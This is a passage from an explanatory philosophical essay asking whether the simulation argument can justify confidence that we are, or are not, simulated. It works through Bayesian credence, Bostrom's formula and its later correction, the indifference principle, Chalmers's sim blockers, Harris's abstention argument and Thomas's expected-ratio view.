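# Can an argument alone make us confident that we are, or are not, living in a simulation?

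## The question, and the probability ideas it needs

The simulation hypothesis is the claim that the world we see and our own minds are processes running on a computer that another civilisation built. Philosophers have long used stories of this kind to ask whether we know anything about the world outside our heads. In *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, Nick Bostrom (2003) instead asked how many simulated people there might be. He started from ordinary estimates of how much computing power an advanced civilisation could have, and assumed that a sufficiently detailed simulation of a brain would be conscious.

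Suppose that for every unsimulated person with experiences like ours there are 999 simulated ones, and that nothing in your experience tells you which sort you are. It then seems that you should be 99.9 percent confident that you are simulated. The puzzle is how one line of arithmetic could justify such confidence about the nature of everything around us, when nobody can step outside to check. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom (2025) attributes the public interest in his argument to the fact that it is short and reaches a remarkable conclusion from fairly simple assumptions. One might equally see that as a reason to be wary of the argument.

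People often confuse the simulation argument with the simulation hypothesis, which is the claim that we are living in a simulation. The argument's conclusion is that at least one of three possibilities holds: nearly all civilisations at our level fail to reach the stage at which they could simulate people with experiences like ours; nearly all that reach it choose not to; or nearly everyone with such experiences is simulated, in which case we almost certainly are too. As Bostrom points out, someone can accept the argument and still reject the hypothesis by thinking that one of the first two possibilities is true.

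He also separates his argument from Descartes's deceiving demon and from the brain in a vat, an imaginary brain that scientists keep in a tank and feed false experiences. People who raise those stories start from doubt and want a reason to stop doubting. He starts from the world as science describes it and gives reasons for changing some of our beliefs about it. A few brains in vats somewhere in an infinite universe would give nobody grounds for serious worry, because what matters is the proportion of minds in that situation.

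### Three senses of "untestable"

People often complain that nobody can test the simulation hypothesis. This complaint can mean several things, some much more damaging than others.

A claim is untestable in principle if no possible observation would bear on it. In *Language, Truth and Logic*, the British philosopher A. J. Ayer gave the example of the metaphysician F. H. Bradley's claim that the Absolute "enters into, but is itself incapable of, evolution and progress". Nobody can describe an observation that would count for or against that. Ayer concluded that such sentences have no literal meaning, but the distinction is useful even to people who think he went too far.

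A claim is untestable in practice if some observation would bear on it but nobody can make that observation yet. Ayer's example, in 1936, was the claim that there are mountains on the far side of the moon. He knew what he would have to look for but had no rocket to get there. A Soviet probe photographed the far side in 1959, so claims that are untestable in practice can later become testable.

Other claims lack a decisive test, meaning that observations can make them more or less probable but never settle them. Ayer thought this was true of every general law, since no finite number of poisonings proves that arsenic is always poisonous. He thought laws couldn't be conclusively refuted either, because a failed prediction may only mean that some background assumption was wrong. If he was right, all of empirical science lacks decisive tests, so the simulation hypothesis's lack of one is hardly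 an objection to it.

The general form of the simulation hypothesis is testable in principle. Bostrom imagines a window popping up in front of you with a message that you are living in a simulation and a link for more information. Even that might not be decisive, because a single pop-up could be explained in the same way he explains reported "glitches in the Matrix", as hallucination, false memory or fraud. A narrower version of the hypothesis, in which the simulators hide every trace of themselves, is nearly untestable in principle. The general version is hard to test in practice because nobody knows of an observation within our reach that would clearly distinguish simulated from unsimulated people.

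### Credence and Bayes' rule

People can have some degree of confidence in a claim they cannot test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* introduces degrees of belief with the example of a speaker who strongly believes that he is alive, is fairly confident that he will stay alive until his next conference talk, and is less confident that the talk will go well. Philosophers call these degrees of belief "credences" and put them on a scale from 0 to 1.

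Two further terms describe how evidence changes a credence. The prior is the credence a claim has before one takes the evidence in question into account. The likelihood is how probable the evidence would be if a given hypothesis were true. Bayes' rule connects them, and it is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the credence in a claim divided by the credence in its denial. (A horse whose odds of winning are 7 to 5 has a 7 in 12 chance.) The rule is:

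posterior odds = prior odds × (likelihood if the hypothesis is true ÷ likelihood if it is false)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) illustrates it with American mortality figures. Of about 275 million Americans alive at the start of 2000, some 2.4 million died that year, so the prior odds that a randomly chosen one died are roughly 1 to 114. If we then learn that this person was 75 or older, the odds change, because 57 percent of those who died were that old, compared with only 5.6 percent of those who lived. The likelihood ratio is about 10, which raises the odds of death to roughly 1 to 11, a probability of 0.082. The person's age is evidence of death only because being that old is more common among the dead than among the living.

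Evidence of that sort can overcome bad priors. Suppose two people start with different odds for a hypothesis, one at 1 to 1,000 and the other at 1,000 to 1. They make ten independent observations, each ten times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. Together, these multiply each person's odds by ten billion. The doubter ends at ten million to 1 in favour and the believer at ten trillion to 1, so for most purposes they now agree.

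If the hypothesis and its rival instead both give each observation a probability of 0.8, each likelihood ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.8, or 1, and ten of them multiply to 1. The doubter's odds stay at 1 to 1,000 and the believer's at 1,000 to 1, even after a million more such observations. When two hypotheses predict the evidence equally well, the posterior odds equal the prior odds, so the evidence cannot correct a bad prior.

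The philosopher Michael Huemer, in *There Is No Pure Empirical Reasoning*, applies the point to a brain in a vat whose captors are giving it a perfect imitation of life in the early twenty-first century. That hypothesis and the ordinary one predict the same experiences, yet we would think someone who believed the vat story close to insane. Since experience does not favour either hypothesis, Huemer concludes that our preference must rest on the priors. He notes that we could avoid this conclusion if our evidence consists of the physical objects we observe, and not merely of how things seem to us, because the two hypotheses would then predict different evidence. Much of the later dispute depends on whether we can understand evidence in this way.

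Likelihoods also make the senses of "untestable" more exact. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, two hypotheses differ in empirical content only if they assign different likelihoods to some possible outcome. So if a claim is untestable in principle, the likelihood ratio is 1 for every possible observation. If it is untestable in practice, the ratio is 1, or near it, for every observation we can now make. A claim lacks a decisive test when no observation makes the ratio zero or infinite.

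If our experiences are about as likely inside a simulation as outside one, they cannot make us confident either way. Any confidence has to come from the odds we assign to being in a simulation before we consider those experiences. The arithmetic about simulated people is in effect an attempt to set those odds by counting people.

### Valid arguments and probable ones

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines a deductive argument as valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. A valid argument can still have false premises and a false conclusion, as in this example: all toasters are made of gold, everything made of gold is a time-travel device, so all toasters are time-travel devices. A sound argument is valid and has true premises. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, so refuting the simulation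 argument would not show that we are not living in a simulation.

In another of the encyclopedia's examples, Elizabeth owns either a Honda or a Saturn, she does not own a Honda, and so she owns a Saturn. Bostrom's argument, if it works, establishes something like the first premise, but with three options instead of two. To reach the simulation hypothesis, one has to rule out the other two options separately.

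David Chalmers gives a clear version of the argument in *Précis of Reality+*, a summary of his book on virtual worlds. He uses "sim blocker" for anything that would keep simulated people from outnumbering unsimulated ones, such as early extinction or the impossibility of conscious simulations. His first premise is that if there are no sim blockers, most beings with humanlike experiences are simulated. His second is that if most such beings are simulated, we probably are. He concludes that if there are no sim blockers, we are probably simulated. The argument is valid, so only its premises are open to dispute.

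The conclusion of a valid argument can also deserve less confidence than each of its premises. If someone has a credence of 0.9 in each of two premises, validity guarantees only that their credence in the conclusion should be at least 0.8, because the two 0.1 chances of error can add up to 0.2.

The word "probably" in Chalmers's second premise signals probabilistic support, meaning that the premises make the conclusion likely to some degree without guaranteeing it. New information can weaken this support even if every original premise stays true, which cannot happen with a valid deduction. The second premise also involves a step from a fact about a population to a credence about oneself, and that step needs its own justification.

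### From a proportion to a credence

Self-locating beliefs are beliefs about who, where or when one is, rather than about what the world as a whole is like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) mentions the metaphor of a person who has a complete map of the world but doesn't know where to put the "you are here" arrow. Similarly, someone could know exactly how many simulated and unsimulated people exist without knowing which kind they are.

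The philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Simulation Expectation*, explains the usual way of placing the arrow with an everyday case. I am a smoker, and one smoker in fifteen develops lung cancer, so my credence that I will develop it should be about 1/15 (odds of 1 to 14). Thomas finds four steps in this:

1. I choose a reference class, the group among whom I count myself. Here it is smokers.
2. I rely on an empirical claim about that group, that one in fifteen develops the disease.
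3. I assume that if I knew nothing else about myself, my credence should match that proportion.
4. I judge that the other things I know about myself make little difference.

In the third step, Thomas claims only that someone who knows just that he is a smoker should think himself equally likely to be any of the smokers there are. He does not claim that credences should always follow observed frequencies. The fourth step is the one that most often fails in ordinary life. For example, a smoker who learns that he has a tumour should stop using 1/15.

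The reasoning about simulations has the same four steps. First, the reference class is people with experiences like ours. Second, the empirical claim is that most of them are simulated. Third, Bostrom proposes a "bland indifference principle", under which your credence in being simulated should be x if a fraction x of observers like you are simulated and you have no evidence about which you are. Fourth, we know nothing about ourselves that is strong evidence against being simulated.

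The simulation argument differs from the smoking case in the evidence for its empirical claim. Doctors can count smokers and follow them for decades, but nobody has counted simulated people. We have to estimate the proportion of people who are simulated from forecasts of what civilisations will be able and willing to do, so the estimate is only as reliable as those forecasts.

### The conditional, the disjunction and the hypothesis

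Someone can be highly confident in any of three claims that sound alike. The conditional is that if there are no sim blockers, we are simulated. The disjunction is that either there are sim blockers or we are simulated. The simulation hypothesis is that we are simulated.

Chalmers's *Online Appendices for Reality+* criticise Bostrom's wording on this point. Suppose we are sure that either there are sim blockers or most people like us are simulated, and highly confident that if most people like us are simulated, we are too. We can then be highly confident that either there are sim blockers or we are simulated, and so that if there are no blockers, we are simulated. But we can't infer that either there are sim blockers or *we should be confident that we are simulated*, because how confident we should be depends on how likely we think the blockers are.

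For example, suppose our credence that we are simulated is 99 percent if there are no sim blockers and, for simplicity, zero if there are some.

| Credence that there are sim blockers | Conditional | Disjunction | Simulation hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 99.1% | 89.1% |
| 50% | 99% | 99.5% | 49.5% |
| 90% | 99% | 99.9% | 9.9% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 99.999% | about 0.1% |

Confidence in the disjunction goes up as the simulation hypothesis becomes less likely. A person who is nearly certain that humanity will die out first can be nearly certain of the disjunction and give the hypothesis almost no credence. Bostrom suggested dividing one's credence roughly evenly among his three possibilities, which gives the hypothesis a probability of about a third.

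The distinction also changes what counts as an objection. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has doubted that simulated brains would be conscious and that anyone would want to make many of them. Chalmers (2024), in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, replies that these doubts don't count against the disjunction, because they are reasons to believe in particular sim blockers. If a critic gave only a 10 percent credence to each of those blockers being absent, and the two were independent, the critic would still have a 1 percent credence that most humanlike beings are simulated. Chalmers thinks that is enough to take the hypothesis seriously, though it is far short of believing it.

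Bostrom asks for high confidence only in the disjunction, whereas Thomas argues that we are much more likely to be simulated than not. Some opponents argue that the likelihoods are unequal because people who really see tables and stars have evidence that simulated people lack. Others accept that we cannot tell whether we are simulated, but deny that this ignorance justifies any definite probability. The argument may also undermine itself, because the science behind the head count would be suspect if we were in a simulation. A few critics think logic or physics already proves that we are not simulated, which would make the head count irrelevant.

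## Bostrom's view: the arithmetic supports one of three possibilities

Bostrom's argument for the three possibilities relies on an assumption about consciousness, an estimate of how much computing power an advanced civilisation would have, a formula for the fraction of people who are simulated, and a rule for turning that fraction into a credence. Critics have challenged each of these. The formula contained a mathematical mistake, which Bostrom later helped to correct.

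### Conscious computers and what they would cost

Substrate-independence is the idea that a mind does not depend on the material that supports it, so a silicon processor could have experiences just as a brain does. Bostrom needs only a modest version of this idea. He assumes that a computer would be conscious if it reproduced the computational processes of a human brain in enough detail, perhaps down to the individual synapses, the connections between neurons. He does not assume that behaving like a person would be enough. He gives no argument for his assumption, but says that others have defended it and that it is widely accepted.

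In *Two New Doubts About Simulation Arguments*, Summers and Arvan (2021) think Bostrom should not take it for granted that a simulated brain would have experiences. They cite findings that the strength of a nerve impulse matters, not just whether it occurs, and that neurons affect one another at a distance through electromagnetic fields. They take this to suggest that the brain is analogue, meaning that it works with continuously varying quantities. If so, and if experience is also a basic feature of matter, as panpsychists believe, a digital copy of a brain might have no experiences, or only incoherent ones. The only other way to live in a simulation would be as a real brain connected to a computer, and they doubt that an advanced civilisation would want many such brains.

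The evidence about neurons does little to undermine substrate-independence unless it is combined with panpsychism. Chalmers points out that brains are noisy, so they cannot rely on infinitely precise timing, and a simulation would only need to be as precise as the noise allows. Panpsychism is harder to dismiss, but Summers and Arvan do not claim to know how likely it is. The reasonable response is probably to treat substrate-independence as uncertain and work out how that affects the simulation argument, as Chalmers does.

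Bostrom's estimates of computing power are about "posthuman" civilisations, by which he means those that have acquired most of the technology that physical laws and the available materials and energy allow. The argument works equally well whether this takes decades or hundreds of thousands of years. One estimate, scaled up from a piece of the retina whose function engineers have reproduced, puts the human brain at 10¹⁴ operations per second. Another, based on the number of synapses and how often they fire, gives 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷. Bostrom multiplies by 100 billion people, 50 years each and 30 million seconds a year, and arrives at 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations for the entire mental history of humankind. (The numbers he lists actually multiply to about 10³⁴ to 10³⁷, but he says that an error of several orders of magnitude would not matter much.)

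He calls a program that reproduces this whole history an "ancestor simulation". A computer with the mass of a large planet could perform about 10⁴² operations per second, using only mechanisms scientists already understand. Even at the corrected upper figure, a millionth of its capacity would be enough to finish one ancestor simulation about every 15 seconds, or about two million a year.

These figures cover the brains but not the world around them. Bostrom thinks simulating the world would take little computing power by comparison, because it only has to be good enough that nobody inside notices anything wrong. The simulators could leave out the interior of the Earth, compress distant galaxies, and fill in microscopic detail when somebody looks through a microscope. If someone noticed a mistake, the simulators could edit that person's memories, or rewind a few seconds and try again. In his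 2025 FAQ, Bostrom uses this to answer critics who calculate the computing power needed to simulate an entire universe. He adds that, with the same computing power, simulators could run a far larger number of simplified simulations than complete ones, so we should not expect to be in a complete one.

The shortcuts may require more computation than this suggests. Chalmers's *Online Appendices for Reality+* give the example of a hurricane, which leaves traces on everything around it. Scientists could in principle analyse those traces and find that a crude model had produced them. Simulators who control which observations people make would have much more freedom to simplify. Nobody knows how much computation would be needed in total, but one planet-sized computer could perform 10⁴² operations every second, which leaves a large margin above 10³⁷.

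### The formula

Bostrom's formula uses the following quantities:

- f_sim is the fraction of all people with humanlike experiences who are simulated.
- f_P is the fraction of civilisations at our level that reach the posthuman stage.
- f_I is the fraction of posthuman civilisations that are interested in running ancestor simulations, or that contain individuals with the interest and the resources to do it.
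- N_I is the average number of ancestor simulations that those interested civilisations run.
- H is the average number of people who live in a civilisation before it becomes posthuman.

For each civilisation there are, on average, H unsimulated people. A fraction f_P × f_I of civilisations run simulations, they run N_I each, and every simulation contains another H people. So for each civilisation there are f_P × f_I × N_I × H simulated people. Dividing the simulated people by everyone, simulated and unsimulated, makes H cancel out:

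f_sim = (f_P × f_I × N_I) ÷ (f_P × f_I × N_I + 1)

Suppose one civilisation in ten becomes posthuman, one in a hundred of those is interested in running ancestor simulations, and each interested civilisation runs a million of them. Then f_P × f_I × N_I is 0.1 × 0.01 × 1,000,000, or 1,000, and f_sim is 1,000 ÷ 1,001, or about 0.999. About 99.9 percent of people are therefore simulated, even though only one civilisation in a thousand runs any ancestor simulations.

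The fraction is below one half only when f_P × f_I is less than 1 ÷ N_I. For example, if interested civilisations run a million simulations each, the fraction is below one half only if fewer than one civilisation in a million runs them.

| Fraction of civilisations that run simulations (f_P × f_I) | f_sim if each runs a million | f_sim if each runs a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a thousand | 99.9% | 99.9999% |
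| 1 in a million | 50% | 99.9% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.1% | 50% |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.0001% | 0.1% |

Bostrom concludes that if N_I is enormous, then f_P is approximately 0, f_I is approximately 0, or f_sim is approximately 1. But if f_P and f_I are both one in a thousand and N_I is a million, only half of people are simulated, and some people would hesitate to call one in a thousand approximately zero. Two moderately small fractions can therefore keep f_sim well below 1, just as one extremely small fraction can, unless N_I is much larger than a million. If N_I is a trillion, the same two fractions put f_sim at 99.9999 percent.

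If f_P is close to zero, humanity will almost certainly never become posthuman, since we have no reason to think our species is specially protected. We might still survive for a very long time, either near our present level or, if civilisation collapses, in small primitive societies that remain on Earth indefinitely.

A value of f_I close to zero would be stranger, because a civilisation counts as interested if it contains even a few rich enthusiasts. Bostrom suggests that every advanced civilisation might come to see ancestor simulations as immoral because of the suffering in them, though they would also have to enforce a ban almost perfectly. Or posthumans might lose interest, because they are too intelligent to learn anything from the simulations and can get pleasure more efficiently by stimulating their brains directly. In either case, nearly every advanced civilisation would have to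 develop in the same direction.

### The mistake and its repair

Cancelling H involves an error that went unnoticed for years. It assumes that civilisations that run simulations had, on average, as many people in their early history as civilisations in general. Bostrom and Kulczycki (2011), in *A Patch for the Simulation Argument*, showed what follows if this assumption is false.

Suppose a universe has only two civilisations. One never becomes posthuman, and a trillion people live in it. The other becomes posthuman after only a billion people have lived in it, and then simulates its own history ten times. Half of all civilisations run simulations, and the average among those is ten, so the formula gives 5 ÷ 6, or 83 percent. But there are only 10 billion simulated people and 1,001 billion unsimulated ones, so the true fraction of people who are simulated is about 1 percent.

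A corrected formula multiplies f_P × f_I × N_I by the ratio of the average early population of civilisations that run simulations to the average for all civilisations. In this example that ratio is about 1/500, which lowers the answer to the correct 1 percent.

Bostrom and Kulczycki offer two repairs. One is to assume that the difference in population is not astronomically large, say no more than a factor of a million, which they consider a very weak assumption. If civilisations that run simulations typically have 100 billion people before they become posthuman, the others would need more than 100 million billion people to violate it. With 20 billion people alive at a time, that would take some 100 million years, which seems long enough for a species either to die out or to develop the technology.

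Their other repair counts only people at our own point in history. They rank people by how close their births were to the creation of the first processor that could run at one megahertz, and consider the person ranked one billionth. Any history contains at most one such person, however many people live in it. Almost every civilisation that runs ancestor simulations will have invented such a processor, so almost every simulated history will contain someone with that rank. That person can therefore ignore the enormous populations that may have lived at other times.

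Both repairs work in principle, but Wehr (2017) found, in the draft *Correcting Errors in the Bostrom/Kulczycki Simulation Arguments*, that the appendix proof for the first uses a much stronger assumption than the one in the text. Bostrom and Kulczycki count 1 percent as "approximately zero" and 99 percent as "approximately one". With those thresholds and a million-fold difference in population, Wehr calculates that a civilisation would have to run nearly a trillion ancestor simulations before it counted as running a "significant number". This follows from the corrected formula, in which 0.01 × 0.01 × a trillion ÷ a million is 100, and 100 ÷ 101 is about 99 percent.

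A trillion simulations may be feasible. At the highest estimate of the computation required, Bostrom's planet-sized computer would need about six months at full capacity. But if a trillion are needed, a civilisation that ran only a billion would not count as running a significant number. The possibility that "almost no civilisation runs a significant number" then becomes much easier to satisfy, and the three-way conclusion is less informative. The repair that uses birth ranks avoids most of this problem. It doesn't depend on population size, and with the same thresholds about a million simulations per civilisation would be enough.

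### Three supports for the bland indifference principle

The formula gives the fraction of people who are simulated. To turn that fraction into a credence that we are simulated, Bostrom uses the bland indifference principle, Cr(SIM | f_sim = x) = x, which says that if we suppose a fraction x of people are simulated, our credence that we are should also be x. He applies this even when those people have different experiences, and he supports it in three ways.

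Bostrom begins with an analogy. Suppose x percent of the population have a certain sequence in their "junk" DNA, the part with no known function. Only a laboratory test can reveal the sequence, and it isn't correlated with anything observable. If you haven't had the test, your credence that you have the sequence should plainly be x percent, even though the carriers all have different lives and personalities.

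This is convincing, but mainly because the example specifies that nothing you can observe is relevant. If carriers were slightly more likely to have freckles, a person without freckles should have a credence below x percent. The analogy therefore supports the principle for people who have no relevant evidence, but doesn't establish whether we are such people. Brian Weatherson, for example, argues that unsimulated people may have evidence that simulated people lack. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz considers another possible difference, that rational people start with very little credence in scenarios where their experiences deceive them. He thinks applying this to simulations is too hasty, since simulated people's ordinary beliefs might be mostly true. Still, carrying an undetected DNA sequence does not deceive anyone, so the analogy could not reveal such a difference.

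Bostrom also argues from betting. If almost everyone is simulated, almost everyone wins if they all bet that they are, and almost everyone loses if they all bet that they aren't. He uses the same reasoning in the FAQ to answer the podcast host Joe Rogan, who suggested that we might be living early, before anyone has made simulations. Bostrom agrees that we might be, but replies that if everyone who will ever have experiences like ours made that guess, nearly all of them would be wrong.

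Choosing the winning side of an even bet only requires a credence above one half, but a small change to the example gives the exact credence. Suppose that 999 of 1,000 people are simulated, and that each person can buy a ticket that pays £1 if its owner is simulated. If everyone buys one, the group receives £999, so it breaks even at 99.9p per ticket, which is the fair price under the bland indifference principle.

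However, the betting argument shows which policy is best for the whole group when everyone has to follow the same one. An individual wants to know about their own bet, and to use the group's results they need a reason to regard themselves as a typical member, which is close to what the principle was supposed to establish. If unsimulated people had some evidence of their own, they could do better by following a different policy. The argument therefore helps people settle on a probability if they already agree that they can't tell which group they belong to, but it is much less persuasive to anyone who disagrees.

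Finally, Bostrom imagines a series of situations in which 98, 99, 99.9 and then 99.9999 percent of people are simulated. If the figure were 100 percent, you could deduce that you are simulated. It would be odd if your credence stayed low throughout the series and then jumped to certainty at the end, so it should approach 100 percent as the figure does.

That seems right, but many rules besides Bostrom's meet this requirement. Someone might believe that their evidence favours being unsimulated by 100 to 1, and so divide the odds of being simulated by 100 each time. When 98 percent of people are simulated, their credence in being simulated is 33 percent. It rises to about 50 percent, then 91 percent, and then 99.99 percent as they go through the series. Their credence approaches certainty smoothly but violates the bland indifference principle at every step. The series does show that a large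 enough majority of simulated people will outweigh evidence of any fixed strength.

Bostrom stresses that the principle is narrow. It requires indifference about which observer we are, but not about which of several theories of the world is true, and he thinks this protects it from the paradoxes that afflict broader principles of indifference. Chalmers relies on an even weaker principle. He would be indifferent between beings whose experiences are exactly like his unless there is some special reason to favour some of them. He considers possible reasons and argues that none is strong enough to make much difference.

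### What we can conclude from it

We don't know what f_sim is, so we have to average over its possible values. On Chalmers's version of the principle, your credence that you are simulated should equal the fraction of people you expect to be simulated. If you think there is a one-third chance that nearly everyone is simulated and a two-thirds chance that hardly anyone is, your credence that you are simulated should be about one third. Thomas notes that this is why Bostrom does not conclude that we are probably simulated.

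The same numbers illustrate Chalmers's objection to Bostrom's wording. Someone whose credence is two thirds that there are sim blockers and one third that we are simulated can be almost certain that one or the other is true, since the two credences add up to 1. But they should give a credence of only two thirds to the claim that either there are sim blockers or *we should be highly confident that we are simulated*. The second half of that claim is false, because one third is not high confidence, so the claim is true only if there are sim blockers.

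Bostrom's paper words the third possibility in two ways, and Chalmers's objection applies only to the first. In the abstract, the possibility is that "we are almost certainly living in a computer simulation", which is naturally read as a claim about how confident we should be. In the conclusion, it is that the fraction of people like us who live in simulations is very close to one. The objection doesn't affect this version because it is a claim about the population, and a further step is needed to infer how confident we should be that we are in a simulation.

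Another safe way to put it comes from a critic. Birch, in *On the Simulation Argument and Selective Skepticism*, takes the argument to be that unless we are confident that posthuman civilisations are extremely rare, or extremely rarely interested in simulating their ancestors, we should give significant credence to being simulated. (He goes on to argue that the argument undermines its own premises.)

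### A longer list of sim blockers

Bostrom's conclusion mentions only two sim blockers, early failure and lack of interest. Chalmers thinks there are several others:

- Intelligent simulated beings may be impossible.
- Conscious simulated beings may be impossible.
- Simulations may take too much computing power.
- Simulators may run simulations but avoid making the people in them conscious.
- Civilisations may create even more unsimulated beings with experiences like ours, such as robots, or biological humans who re-enact history on other planets.
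- We may be the only humanlike civilisation in our galaxy, and may happen never to create simulated people.

Bostrom assumes that computers can be conscious and that there will be enough computing power to run the simulations. Chalmers finds it fairly arbitrary to rule out some doubts by assumption and include others in the conclusion, and he would rather put them all in the conclusion. In his version, we should be highly confident that one of three things is true: we are simulated, humanlike simulated beings are impossible, or they are possible but few humanlike unsimulated beings will create them.

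Adding "computers can't be conscious" and "there won't be enough computing power" to Bostrom's three possibilities makes the conclusion safer, but it doesn't make the simulation hypothesis more likely. Suppose your credence is 0.8 that computers can be conscious and 0.9 that there will be enough computing power, and that these are independent. Your credence that both assumptions are true is then 0.72, and Bostrom's argument can guarantee only that much confidence in his three possibilities. With the two additions, you can be nearly certain that something on the list is true. But if you divide the 0.72 evenly among Bostrom's three possibilities, the simulation hypothesis gets 0.24 with either list.

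We can also infer less about the future from Chalmers's longer list. From his shorter list, Bostrom infers that unless we are simulated, our descendants will almost certainly never run an ancestor simulation. On Chalmers's list, we could be unsimulated even if our descendants ran vast numbers of detailed simulations of the twenty-first century, as long as nobody in them was conscious.

The list becomes trivial if a sim blocker is *anything* that keeps simulated people from outnumbering unsimulated ones. It is then true by definition that simulated people will outnumber unsimulated ones if there are no sim blockers, and someone could be certain of that without knowing anything about computers. We learn something only by naming specific blockers and judging how likely each one is.

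The possibility that ours is the only civilisation deserves more attention than it usually gets. Bostrom argues that a general lack of interest in simulations would require countless civilisations to converge on the same behaviour, which sounds improbable. But a single civilisation could die out early or decide against simulations without any convergence, and as Chalmers says, this seems more plausible than the same thing happening everywhere.

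### Would civilisations refuse to run simulations?

In *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, the philosopher Keith Raymond Harris builds on work by fellow philosopher Preston Greene to argue that running ancestor simulations would be too dangerous. If so, many civilisations might after all converge on not running them.

If simulated people can become posthuman, they can run their own simulations, and the people inside those can do the same. Every level ultimately runs on the computers of the unsimulated civilisation at the bottom, which are presumably finite. At some point, one more simulation would overload them, or people at a lower level would foresee this and shut down whatever was using so much computing power. Either way, a civilisation that started a simulation could cause its own destruction. No civilisation can be sure that it is unsimulated, so each has a strong reason not to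 start one if it wants to survive.

One objection is that the risk to any particular civilisation would be tiny, because it is unlikely to be the one that overloads the system. Harris replies that a civilisation's simulation could overload it indirectly, because the simulated people might create further levels. More efficient computers would not remove the danger, since they could support more levels but not infinitely many. A civilisation also can't check how much spare capacity remains, because it can only measure the resources of what may be a simulated world.

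Another objection is that civilisations often ignore threats to their survival, as we seem to have done with nuclear weapons and climate change. Harris thinks those cases are different because a country that disarms or cuts emissions alone makes a sacrifice while others carry on, whereas any civilisation can reduce its own risk by not running simulations, whatever the others do. He also thinks that a civilisation old enough to have the technology has probably shown some ability to avoid disaster.

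Bostrom replies on his website, *The Simulation Argument*, that the convergence would have to be very strong. Most people like us could still be simulated if a tiny fraction of civilisations valued simulations more than their own safety, or if a few members of a civilisation ran them against everyone else's interests. Suppose that one civilisation in ten becomes posthuman, that Harris's argument persuades 99.9 percent of those, and that the rest run a million simulations each. In Bostrom's formula, f_P × f_I × N_I is then 0.1 × 0.001 × 1,000,000, or 100, so 99 percent of people are still simulated. For that share to fall below half, the argument would have to persuade more than 99,999 in every 100,000 posthuman civilisations, and every member of them with a large enough computer.

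That is a lot to expect from a prudential argument, particularly one that weakens as people accept it. Civilisations refrain from creating simulations because they fear that they are simulated, but if they all refrain, hardly anyone is simulated and there is less to fear. Harris sees some irony in this, and he notes Greene's finding that the expected benefit of creating simulations is unstable for the same reason. He concludes only that it is premature to give a relatively high probability to our being simulated, not that we are unsimulated. His argument is a good reason to raise one's credence in abstention somewhat, but given the arithmetic, it is hard to see how it could raise that credence close to 1.

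### How confident are they?

In the FAQ, Bostrom gives the simulation hypothesis a "substantial probability". He usually declines to give a number, partly because it would suggest more precision than he has. Harris attributes a figure of about 20 percent to an essay Bostrom published in 2005. Bostrom doesn't think there is very strong evidence for or against any of the three possibilities. People often tell him that they accept the argument and that one of the possibilities is obviously true, but they disagree about which one. He suspects that many of them, perhaps all, are overconfident.

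His earlier advice to divide our credence roughly evenly among the three possibilities has less support than the rest of the argument. The bland indifference principle can't justify it, since by his own account it applies to which observer we are, not to which theory is true. The result also depends on how we divide up the options. If we divided our credence evenly among the simulation hypothesis and the eight sim blockers that Bostrom and Chalmers name between them, the hypothesis would get 11 percent instead of 33. In the FAQ, Bostrom asks only that we give each possibility some non-negligible probability, which is easier to defend.

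In *David Chalmers on Reality+*, a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, Chalmers uses a different method to estimate the probability that we are simulated. He says he is more than 50 percent confident that conscious humanlike simulations are possible and, if they are, more than 50 percent confident that civilisations will create many of them. Multiplying the two gives a probability of at least 25 percent that most humanlike beings are simulated, and so roughly the same probability that we are. He calls all of this extremely speculative.

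The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2024), in *Let's hope we're not living in a simulation*, puts his credence that we are living in a simulation at about 0.1 to 1 percent. Someone could accept Bostrom's formula, his indifference principle and Chalmers's way of multiplying probabilities, and still reach that range by lowering each of Chalmers's two 50 percent estimates to between 3 and 10 percent.

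## Thomas's view: being simulated is far more likely than not

Thomas reaches a stronger conclusion than Bostrom from much the same facts. He argues that, given our evidence, we are far more likely to be simulated than not, and he doesn't need to assume that our descendants will probably run simulations.

He compares only these two options and sets aside the possibility that we are Boltzmann brains, short-lived brains that form with false memories when matter fluctuates at random. His conclusion is about what our evidence supports, so it could be correct even if conscious simulations are impossible and we don't know it.

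### From a ratio to an expected ratio

The simplest way to get from Bostrom's reasoning to the simulation hypothesis is to add the premise that simulated people greatly outnumber unsimulated ones. Thomas thinks we have little evidence for this premise, and it is hard to see how we could get much. Suppose we learned that our descendants will create a thousand simulated people for every person in our world. If our world is the unsimulated one, simulated people are the majority. But if we are in a simulation, the unsimulated people live somewhere we have never observed, and there could be any number of them.

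He therefore uses a different premise, that *if we are unsimulated*, the expected ratio of simulated to unsimulated people is high. An expected ratio is the average of the possible ratios, weighted by their probabilities. Similarly, a ticket with a 1 in 100 chance of winning £1 million has an expected value of £10,000, even though it will almost certainly win nothing.

The "if" deals with the problem about evidence. If we are unsimulated, the world we observe is the one at the bottom, so what we know about computers and human behaviour bears directly on how many simulations its inhabitants will run. Because the premise uses an average, it can be true even if the ratio is probably zero. Thomas also counts only people who live on minor variants of twenty-first-century Earth, so simulated wizards and Romans don't affect the ratio.

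He thinks Bostrom's estimates of computing power support this premise much better than they support the claim that simulated people are the majority. Our descendants may well never simulate their ancestors, but they could simulate vast numbers of them with little of their computing power, perhaps on a whim. Even a small chance of an enormous ratio of simulated to unsimulated people is enough to make the average ratio high. Thomas only sketches this empirical case, and accepts that someone could resist his argument by disputing it.

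### Calibration and its consequence

Thomas restates the bland indifference principle in terms of odds and calls it "calibration". Under this principle, if you know only that you belong to the reference class and that it contains r simulated people for every unsimulated one, your odds of being simulated should be r to 1.

Thomas relies on the intuitive plausibility of calibration and describes such principles as relatively uncontroversial. But *Against Self-Location* (2024) argues that we are not rationally required to assign any particular credences of this kind, so being highly confident that one is simulated is as permissible as being highly confident that one isn't. Someone who agrees can reject Thomas's argument at this step.

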